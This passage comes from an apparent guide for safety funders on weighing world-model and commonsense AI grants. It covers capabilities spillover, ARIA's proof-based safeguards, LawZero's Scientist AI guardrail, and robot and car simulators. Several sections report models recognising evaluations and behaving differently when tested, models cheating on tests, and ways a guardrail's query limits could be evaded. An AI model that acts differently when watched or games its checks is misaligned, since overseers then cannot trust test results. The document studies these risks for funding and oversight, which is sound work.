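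This is a good argument, and its strength depends mainly on how much sooner the project delivers the improvement than ordinary progress would. Suppose that 10,000 household robots cause 200 injuries a year that better hazard recognition would prevent, and that ordinary progress will bring the improvement to these robots in three years. A project that delivers it in one year prevents about 400 injuries. One that takes two and a half years prevents about 100, and one that takes more than three prevents none. These figures assume that the manufacturer installs the improvement as soon as it is ready.

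Applicants who make this argument should say which robots they mean, whether those robots can run the improved model, and whether the manufacturer has agreed to install it. They should also explain why the manufacturer can't prevent the same injuries by keeping its robots away from stoves until the improved model is available.

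## Estimating how much the work speeds up capable agents

A project that makes robots safer two years sooner will often make them more useful that much sooner too. Funders therefore need to estimate how much sooner a grant would bring more capable agents, and how much harm their earlier arrival might do.

### What an agent gains from better forecasts

An agent with a better world model can plan further ahead because errors build up more slowly. If each step of a forecast is right 99 percent of the time, a 69-step plan has about an even chance of going entirely as expected. At 99.9 percent, the same is true of a 693-step plan. (This assumes independent errors and no corrections along the way, so real agents can do better.)

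An agent can also practice long tasks inside an accurate world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned to do it by studying recordings and then practicing inside its own world model, without playing the real game. It got a diamond in only 0.7 percent of attempts, but no earlier agent had managed it from recordings alone.

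This kind of practice reduces the number of real trials an agent needs. Dreamer 4 outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from about 100 times as much data. For a household robot, every real trial takes time and may break a glass, so practicing inside a model saves time and is somewhat safer.

What an agent learns this way can also carry over to new places. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta, including LeCun, trained a world model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They used the model to plan how robot arms would pick up and move objects in two labs that were not in the training data. The arms succeeded with unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time.

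Robots have since begun to do this kind of work in factories. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That figure is for the whole system, so we can't infer from it how much a better world model contributed.

Applicants can measure all of these gains on their own robot. They could report how many steps it completes before it needs help, how many real trials it needs to learn a new job, and how well it works in a home it has never seen. If these numbers improve a lot, the grant will probably speed up capable agents, even if the applicants only wanted to prevent accidents.

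### Recognizing a test

An agent that understands its situation may also realize that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have considered this without believing it or behaving differently because of it.

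In Anthropic's own audits, a judge found that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its decisions in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

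Recognizing a test can make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real coding sessions, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The tests matched the real sessions only approximately, but the study is a good reason not to assume that models always look better when they know they are being tested.

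Supporters of more capable models could point out that larger Claude models look better aligned in Anthropic's automated checks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that these results are harder to interpret because the models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

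Commonsense training could add to the problem of systems recognizing when they are being tested, because it teaches them what ordinary situations look like. OpenAI says its models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A robot that has seen thousands of kitchens might likewise notice that a test kitchen has unusually many pan handles sticking out over the stove. Applicants who promise to improve a robot's understanding of its surroundings should therefore compare its test results with what it does in ordinary use.

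### Safer robots get more use

People may use robots more when the robots are safer, but earlier estimates of prevented accidents assumed that use would stay the same. A family that refuses a robot that causes an accident in 2 percent of its tasks may accept one that does so in 1 percent. If a project halves the accident rate but use triples, the number of accidents rises by 50 percent.

| Situation (invented) | Tasks | Accident rate | Accidents |
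|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the project | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| After the project | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |
| Use grows anyway, without the project | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

If the improvement caused all the growth, the project raised the number of accidents from 20 to 30. If use would have grown anyway, perhaps because robots became cheaper, the project cut accidents from 60 to 30. So with the same robots, tasks and accident rates, the project could have improved safety or worsened it, depending on why use grew.

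Usually, the project will have caused some of the growth in tasks but not all of it. If it caused a share *q* of the 2,000 extra tasks, there would have been 60 − 40*q* accidents without it. That equals 30, the number of accidents with the project, when *q* is 0.75. So in this example, the project reduced accidents if it caused less than three-quarters of the growth.

Reviewers can get some idea of *q* by asking what limits sales. If customers mostly complain about the price, fewer accidents may not change demand much. If the manufacturer keeps the robot out of kitchens because of its accident record and plans to lift the restriction after the project, the project would cause most of the extra kitchen use. A staggered release would provide better evidence, since the manufacturer could compare use in homes with the improvement to use in similar homes without it.

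Total accidents may fall even if robots cause more of them. Suppose people used to do those 2,000 extra tasks themselves and had accidents in 3 percent of them. Before the project, robots caused 20 accidents and people caused 60, for a total of 80. Afterward, the total was 30. Waymo makes a similar argument when it compares its cars with human drivers. The argument works when robots take over tasks that people were already doing, but not when the tasks are new or when owners start leaving a robot alone with a toddler.

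### A small grant in a crowded field

Whether a grant speeds up capable agents depends on what would have happened without it. Companies are already investing heavily in world models. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build them at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in its seed round (rounded to $1 billion in Dina's 2026 *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, announced $1 billion in funding in February 2026.

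AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a growing number of founders who are turning from chatbots to AI that can find its way around a world. One of them, Louis Castricato, quit his studies at Brown University to start the company Overworld because he thought the fundamental research on language models was basically finished.

Suppose AMI and World Labs spend their combined $2.03 billion over two years, and progress is proportional to spending. An extra $1 million grant would then bring progress forward by just under nine hours. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers get in one another's way and compete for the same computing power. A rough guess from one side of the debate over safety research is that 10 percent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only 3 percent. At that rate,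 the grant would bring progress forward by less than three hours. These calculations leave out what Google, Meta and other large companies spend on world models.

This calculation suggests that the project would do almost no harm, but it applies to the benefits too. In the earlier example, 10,000 household robots caused 200 injuries a year that better hazard recognition would prevent. Delivering that improvement nine hours sooner prevents about a fifth of one injury, which is not much for $1 million. An applicant can't reasonably dismiss the risks because companies will build the same world model anyway, and then take credit for every accident the model prevents.

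The same grant would speed up neglected work much more. If companies were spending only $2 million a year on a hazard checker for these robots, the grant would equal six months of their spending. Assuming again that progress is proportional to spending, it would prevent about 100 injuries. A reviewer should therefore compare the grant with spending on the particular product, since a checker can be neglected even when investors are putting billions into world models.

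### When others copy the idea

Comparing budgets works for routine research, but it can badly underestimate the effect of a new idea. If a small team finds a better way to train world models and publishes it, AMI, Google and everyone else can use it on their own data and computers. The acceleration then depends on how much they spend, and hardly at all on the size of the team's grant.

This possibility deserves some weight because ideas account for much of AI's recent progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Yet IT之家 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's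 version of a general capability index. o1 and o3 had learned to reason through problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Other companies soon built reasoning models too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that algorithms become roughly six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an idea that lets everyone get 10 percent more out of the same computing power would bring progress forward by log(1.1)/log(6) = 0.053 years, or about 19 days. That is around 50 times the nine hours from the budget comparison. An idea that doubled efficiency would bring progress forward by more than four months.

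Very few $1 million grants will produce such an idea. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a small team may not have enough to test its idea on large models. But outsiders sometimes see what richer teams have missed. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki notes that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers overlooked for years.

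Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a large number of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, the grant's counterfactual effect would shrink, because someone else, or their model, might soon find the same idea. If a competitor would have made the discovery 10 days later, the grant brings progress forward by at most 10 days rather than 19.

Ideas that need little compute are easy to overlook in rules about compute. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much work as capabilities work rather than too little, but they treat anything that needs little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on a company's total compute, but a research funder can't rely on it, because a grant's most influential result may be a method that takes an afternoon to try.

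Companies may copy safety ideas too, and a good method for making robots check for hazards could prevent far more accidents if many companies used it than if only its inventors did. Reviewers should ask what other developers would do with the method. Publication increases the capabilities externality if most of them would use it to finish more jobs, or the safety gain if most would use it to block dangerous plans.

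### How much spillover to accept

Hendrycks advises safety researchers to aim for as few capabilities externalities as possible, even when they expect the safety gain to outweigh them. He agrees that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. But he doesn't trust people to judge it case by case, because the effects are uncertain, competition is intense, and researchers easily persuade themselves that whatever they want to work on is safe.

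He also thinks researchers have plenty of other options that do little for general capabilities, including work on noticing unusual inputs and resisting deliberate attacks. He warns against improving general world models as a way of teaching machines ethics. He allows that there would be more reason to accept some gain in capabilities if safety research ever became impossible without it.

Other safety researchers think this approach gives up too much. They would rather have 10 units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress with none. A lot of useful safety work solves problems that also annoy customers, such as models that confidently make things up. By one rough estimate from this side, if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent.

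Training models on human feedback is the standard example for both sides. Hendrycks's side argues that safety researchers' work on it helped OpenAI release ChatGPT much sooner, which drew Google and many billions of dollars into the AI race. Their opponents blame OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT free and open to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but a funder usually can't control what companies do with published research.

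The two sides disagree less about commonsense proposals than they appear to. Even people who accept small externalities tend to be wary of advancing capabilities first to study safety later, because the safety work can usually wait until more capable models arrive anyway. Their argument supports a project with a large, direct safety gain and a little spillover much more strongly than it supports a general world model that might someday make a good checker.

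### Would planning make agents easier to control?

LeCun would object to treating a better world model as a side effect. He argues that an agent that plans with a world model is easier to control than a language model that produces its answer one piece at a time. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes an agent that, like the household robot, picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost is built in, so the agent can't learn to change it. Developers can also add guardrails by requiring that the predicted risk, *R*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) in the earlier notation, stay below a limit.

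This design makes unwanted behavior easier to correct. If the household robot keeps pulling the cloth, its makers can check whether it predicted that the glass would break and, if so, raise the penalty for breaking it without retraining the whole system. A language model encodes its predictions and preferences in the same network, so it's much harder to change one without disturbing the other.

But the guardrail only works for harms that someone has included and that the world model predicts correctly. Planning can also make the model's mistakes worse, because the agent searches for plans that look good, and some look good only because the forecast is wrong. Suppose a robot evaluates 100 quick but dangerous plans, and its world model has a 1 percent chance of failing to predict the danger in each. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one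 dangerous plan gets past the guardrail. The robot will then rank it above the slower, safe plans.

This is partly an argument for LeCun's research, because a more accurate world model would let fewer such plans through. It would also let the robot search through more plans and take on longer jobs, so the net effect on safety is uncertain. Controllability depends on the whole design, and a grant that improves only the world model *f* doesn't make anyone adopt the guardrail *R*. Applicants who cite LeCun's argument should show that their project includes the guardrail and tests whether it holds up when the robot searches hard for faster plans. They should also explain what their project would add to the work AMI can already fund with its billion dollars.

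### Adding up benefits and harms

The considerations above fit into a simple formula for a grant's net benefit:

*N* = *S* − *H* × *A* − *K*

*S* is the value of the harm the grant prevents compared with not making it, minus the harm from any accidents due to extra use it causes. *A* is the number of days by which the grant brings forward more capable agents, *H* is the harm done by each day of earlier arrival, and *K* is the cost of the grant. The grant breaks even when *H* = (*S* − *K*)/*A*.

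The next table applies the formula to three $1 million grants. All the assumptions are illustrative, though the 19 days come from the earlier example of an idea that makes everyone's computing power go 10 percent further.

| Illustrative assumptions, money in $ millions | Routine world-model training | Neglected hazard checker | Training idea that everyone copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harm prevented (*S*) | 0.2 | 5 | 10 |
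| Days of acceleration (*A*) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Harm per day of acceleration (*H*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the grant (*K*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net benefit (*N*) | −0.9 | 3.5 | −10 |
| Break-even *H* | −8 | 8 | 0.47 |

The routine training is a poor use of safety money because it does hardly any good, though it also does hardly any harm. Its break-even value is negative, so to justify paying for it, a funder would have to believe that getting capable agents a day earlier is worth $8 million to the world. Some people believe something like that because capable agents might speed up medical progress, but that is an argument for funding capabilities research.

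The copied idea prevents the most harm, but it's the worst of the three if each day of acceleration does $1 million of harm. If each day did only $250,000 of harm, the idea's net benefit would be $4.25 million, slightly more than the checker's, which would be about $3.9 million. Two reviewers could therefore agree about everything the project would do and still disagree about whether to fund it, because they differ on how dangerous faster progress is.

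There is no good way to measure *H*. For someone worried mainly about catastrophes, it could be very large. If an extra year to prepare would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, that year is worth $10 billion, or about $27 million a day. At that value, even the hazard checker has a net benefit of about −$9.7 million.

That last result holds only if the checker speeds up the kind of system that could cause such a disaster. A small model that recognizes pan handles may make household robots more popular without speeding up the most powerful AI systems, in which case *A* is close to zero for the risk that makes *H* so large. A general method for training world models would be harder to keep out of those systems. Reviewers should estimate *A* separately for the robots in the proposal and for the systems they are most worried about, and try a high and a low value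 of *H* for each. If the sign of the answer changes within that range, the applicants haven't shown that the grant would reduce risk.

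## Judging world models kept apart from the acting agent

Commonsense research has the strongest case for safety funding when the world model never controls anything. The model can predict what a robot's plan would do, or simulate an environment for testing the robot, while a separate system chooses the robot's actions. Of the products researchers might propose, plan checkers and simulators come closest to this arrangement.

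Three large efforts keep the world model separate from the acting agent: a UK government program, a nonprofit's "Scientist AI", and the simulators that Waymo and Google DeepMind use for cars and robots. Much the same objection applies to all of them, because a model good enough to reject bad plans can also help an agent find effective ones.

### Proving that an action is safe

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024. Its original design combines three things:

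- a formal world model, meaning a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which states exactly what must not happen, for example by limiting how much more likely harm may be than if the system did nothing
- a certificate, which proves that the system's actions meet the specification if the world model is right

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, lists several kinds of certificate. One kind, called a supermartingale, works like a danger score. Suppose the household robot's makers want to prove that it will break a glass at most 2 percent of the time. They need a score *B* for every possible situation *s* that meets four conditions:

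1. *B*(*s*) is never negative.
2. *B*(*s*) is at most 0.02 when the robot starts.
3. *B*(*s*) is at least 1 whenever the glass is broken.
4. According to the world model, the robot's next action never raises the expected score.

If the glass broke more than 2 percent of the time, the average score would have to exceed 0.02, which the fourth condition rules out. Finding such a score can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI system can do the searching and people need to trust only the small program that checks the result.

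The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the specification allows a 10 percent chance of breakage. The robot's crude world model from earlier put the chance at 5 percent when it was really 60 percent, so the robot could pull the cloth with a valid proof that this met the specification. Ammann recognizes that we must then trust the specification and the assumptions, and wants monitors that check whether real observations still fit the model. These monitors would help after a few unexpected results, but they wouldn't prevent the first glass from breaking.

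Common sense matters here because someone has to put facts about cloths and glasses into the formal model, and McCarthy and the builders of Cyc found such facts hard to write down. ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where the rules are more exact. DARPA has already shown that formally verified software can withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann lists robots in human environments only as a possible application.

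### A funder that stopped paying for what would come anyway

ARIA had also planned to fund a dedicated team to develop specialized machine learning for this work. It canceled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the program needed would arrive soon "by default", and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

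ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work, about 31 percent of the program's budget, to tools for building formal models and checking proofs. This is an example of a funder applying the counterfactual test to its own plans. The abilities were as useful as before, but ARIA no longer expected its money to speed up their development much.

The decision was based on a forecast, and nobody can observe what the canceled team would have achieved. In support of the forecast, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The result suggests that general models were catching up with specialized ones, although writing software is different from proving it safe.

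Proposals to teach AI systems common sense face this problem at least as much, since a project adds nothing if general models learn the same things before it finishes. ARIA's expectations changed within about a year and a half of the program's start, and it could act on the change because it hadn't yet committed the next phase's funding.

ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that requires proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the program concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with secure software. Any checker, however good, prevents little harm if the people running the risky systems don't have to use it.

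Dalrymple acknowledges that the new plan has a capabilities externality of its own. He expects AI companies to train their next models on the open-source tools, which would make those models better at formal reasoning. He calls this a win-win because the improved models would make the tools more valuable. He also points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case and tests cover only some. That is an advantage, given how often models cheat on tests. But under the strict rule that Dean and Larsen proposed for audits, training models on these tools would count as capabilities work.

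### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Donors gave $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. Given a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030," the core of the system returns the probability that it is true.

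Bengio worries that today's models pick up goals nobody intended, first by imitating people, who have goals, and then when developers reward them for answers that people like. LawZero's design tries to keep a model from picking up goals in either way.

To avoid imitation, Scientist AI uses contextualization, which means rewriting the training data to attribute claims to whoever made them. Software would record measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. For example, "this glass is unbreakable" would become "the seller's website stated in 2025 that this glass is unbreakable". Whether the glass is unbreakable becomes a hidden variable, which the system estimates from all the evidence. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, give the example of an internet flooded with claims that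 the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would start repeating them, whereas Scientist AI should mostly learn more about the people who make them.

The design uses consequence invariance to discourage the predictor from learning to please or manipulate. Training rewards the predictor for matching a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone hears its prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then makes his forecast accurate by throwing the game. If developers trained a predictor on the results of its own published forecasts, it would have a similar incentive to make them come true.

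The rule excludes reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes. It even bars developers from choosing between two versions by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. The predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own answers, as long as the question specifies the answer ("suppose you said 30 percent").

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define this mathematically. Let σ be any relabeling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor *Q* must satisfy

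*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every statement *y* and context *x*. In other words, if two futures are equally likely, the predictor has to treat them alike.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step up or down at a time, with odds that depend partly on the predictor's output. If up and down are mirror images, any pull toward +5 comes with an equal pull toward −5, so the predictor can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. They acknowledge that it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

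A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses to the estimator, which assigns the probabilities. (The 2026 safety paper calls them the Explainer and the Predictor.) If the question is whether the glass will break, the generator might propose that it matters whether the glass is full. If the estimator assigns a 50 percent probability to the glass being full, and the probability of breaking is 80 percent for a full glass and 40 percent for an empty one, the answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, because the estimator evaluates whatever it proposes.

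Scientist AI could then act as a separate checker, which LawZero calls a guardrail. It estimates the probability of harm with and without a proposed action, converts both to log-odds, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a limit. Suppose the glass has a 1 percent chance of breaking if the robot does nothing, 2 percent if the robot carries it to the counter, and 60 percent if the robot pulls the cloth. Carrying the glass raises the log-odds by 0.7 and pulling the cloth raises them by 5.0, so with a limit of 1 the guardrail allows the first and blocks the second. Since doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice, Bengio and colleagues call for replacing it with a safe default action when the guardrail checks an agent.

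### What LawZero's safety case proves

The safety case that LawZero published in July 2026 deals with the possibility that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" means that using the predictor, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The main theorem is

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Among untrained predictors with roughly the same training error, *R* is the largest fraction that would be dangerous. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

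The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions once you assume that *C* has some limit. The more important question is whether *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this rather than measurements. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so training doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors.

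They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

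Bengio and colleagues present that figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates how lonely people respond to flattery might get most of those 10,000 messages wrong at once, and the fraction of such predictors could be much closer to 1 percent than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede in the paper's appendix that their argument weakens if training barely penalizes the kind of errors that cause harm, which seems to be the weakest point in their case.

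The argument also assumes that the data contain enough information to recognize the hazard, and that the guardrail is adequate when the predictions are as good as the data allow. Someone still has to build the software that contextualizes the data, because the paper gives requirements for it but no finished method. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice, but researchers could test the claim that *R* is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

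LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor from its case. A robot that breaks a glass because its predictor lacked an everyday fact has made an honest mistake, so applicants can't cite the theorem as evidence that better common sense prevents accidents. The theorem concerns the risk that the checker itself might have goals.

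The paper contains no experiments, though it proposes several. One is to check whether a predictor answers differently when asked whether something is true than when asked whether somebody claimed it. Another is to retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. It would be sensible for a safety funder to pay for the retraining experiment.

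LawZero has published an experiment on Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of the same types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is being trained.

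### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor with no goals can still become the main part of an agent that has one. In the case of the household robot, a short program would be enough:

1. A language model suggests 100 ways to clear the table.
2. The program asks the predictor how likely each one is to leave the table clear within a minute.
3. The robot carries out the one with the highest probability.

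Only the program contains the goal of clearing the table, so nobody has to retrain the predictor. The robot gets better at reaching that goal whenever the predictor improves. According to TRT World, Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, a predictor that can supervise the most capable agents would also be very useful to anyone building such agents.

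LawZero doesn't dispute that the predictor could be used in an agent. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't rule this out, and LawZero is itself researching such agents. Its main reply is that the goal would be written in code that people can inspect, instead of hidden in a neural network. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an outer program receives the goal and makes the plans, and the predictor estimates the benefits and harms before any important action.

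This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals. An agent built this way may well be safer than one that learned its goals by trial and error. But anyone who has the predictor can write a different goal into the code or leave out the guardrail, so the reply is much weaker against the worry that the project will speed up the development of capable agents.

Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict access. Users could ask only factual questions, not what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. A second copy of the system would reject questions whose answers seemed likely to cause harm. These limits should make misuse harder but would do little to stop the table-clearing program. "If the robot does this, will the table be clear in a minute?" is a factual question about a harmless task.

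### Simulators for cars and robots

The case for simulators is more practical, because some tests are too dangerous to run in the real world. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot causes an accident in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks in a row without an accident. They should not run thousands of trials in which a robot handles real knives near real toddlers.

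In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera images and lidar, which are laser measurements of distance. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe new conditions in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way.

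Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well simulated drives predict real ones. One of its examples is a flooded street. Two months later, the Waymo car described earlier failed to stop for a flooded road. The simulator may have had nothing to do with that failure, but the incident shows that simulating a hazard doesn't guarantee the car will handle it well.

Google DeepMind has published much better evidence for robots. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. The robot's control software then responded to the generated video as if it were real. The team tested eight versions of the software on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.

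The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately on familiar scenes. The researchers also tested the best version in scenes with an added colored cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86 across these changes. For each kind of change, the researchers also took the largest real difference in success that the simulator put in the wrong order, and these differences averaged 6 percentage points. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were also consistently too low, so the simulator is better for comparing robots than for estimating how often one will fail.

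The safety tests are the most relevant part for a funder. The researchers generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, then watched what the simulated robot did. It touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block, and it closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close the laptop. The real robot also behaved unsafely when the researchers set up these scenes with real props. They don't report how many hazards the simulator missed or how often it raised a false alarm, which a buyer or regulator would need to know.

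The simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, and people had to score them. Objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere, and the simulator had trouble when the robot touched things, especially small ones. It might well be unable to simulate a cloth sliding out from under a glass.

Waymo already uses its simulator for training as well as testing. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the simulated worlds as a place for the driving technology to train on rare situations. Choromanski and colleagues suggest the milder step of using the failures they found to decide what training data to collect. In one of those failures, the robot was told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush but went for a familiar banana.

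Waymo says that practicing for rare dangers in simulation makes its cars safer on real roads. That is probably true, and it makes sense to fix a dangerous flaw once it is found. But training in a simulator makes it a less reliable test, because the system may learn the simulator's quirks. Suppose a robot handles 60 percent of hazards safely both in the simulator and in reality. After training in the simulator, it handles 90 percent safely there but only 70 percent in reality. Its developer could then advertise a 30-point improvement when the real improvement is 10 points.

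A company that needs a simulator to sell its product will probably build one without safety funding. It has less reason to publish how many real hazards the simulator misses, so safety funders would probably add more by paying for that measurement than by paying for the simulator.

### Features that limit reuse

Applicants can't make reuse impossible, but how they build and release a world model affects how easy it is to reuse and whether anyone would notice.

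| Feature | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports only listed harms | A planner learns little about whether a plan will work | Someone with a copy retrains it |
| Users send questions to a service and never get a copy | Outsiders can't retrain the model or remove its guardrail | The owner can do both |
| The service limits and records questions | Planning requires far more questions than checking | Users spread their questions over several accounts |
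| The model covers one narrow system, such as a pump | It is of little use for other tasks | The method may still transfer |
| An outside group keeps some test scenes secret | Training on the simulator shows up as a gap in scores | The scenes leak |

The number of queries to a world model can help show whether it is used as a guardrail or for planning. Suppose a robot takes 200 actions a day. A guardrail needs two estimates of harm for each action, one with the action and one without, which makes 400 queries. A planner that compares 100 options before each action needs 20,000, and these estimate success instead of harm. Limiting queries also gives the robot fewer chances to find a dangerous plan that the guardrail wrongly approves.

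Some of these features conflict with good scientific practice. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to be open source or freely licensed by default so that others can examine and build on them. Outside experts also find mistakes that a developer misses. But once a trained predictor is public, nobody can count the questions people ask it. A project could publish its methods and test results while offering the trained model only through a hosted service, although that wouldn't help if the method itself makes agents more capable.

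The developer is the hardest to guard against, because it has the model, the test scenes and usually a robot to improve. Applicants who say their model will only check or test should be willing to let someone else hold the secret test scenes and inspect the records. If the developer also sells the robot, the reviewer should assume it will use the model for training unless the grant agreement forbids it.

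## Setting eligibility rules and deciding four sample proposals

A funder decides whether a proposal belongs in its safety budget before it writes the grant agreement. Several funders have published rules for this decision, and the rules differ considerably on which work qualifies.

### Where funders have drawn the line

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) came closest to a rule against general commonsense training. Its 2023 call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now archived, offered $20 million over two years with two private funders. The call excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

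A project to teach a household robot general everyday knowledge would probably fail this rule, because the robot would break fewer glasses mainly by getting better at everything. A checker that stops the robot from pulling the cloth would probably pass. However, the rule covers only performance measures "unrelated to safety", so applicants could argue that a commonsense score is related to safety.

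NSF's other requirements are harder to get around. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. Projects costing more than $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual system. A promise to improve common sense doesn't meet any of these requirements.

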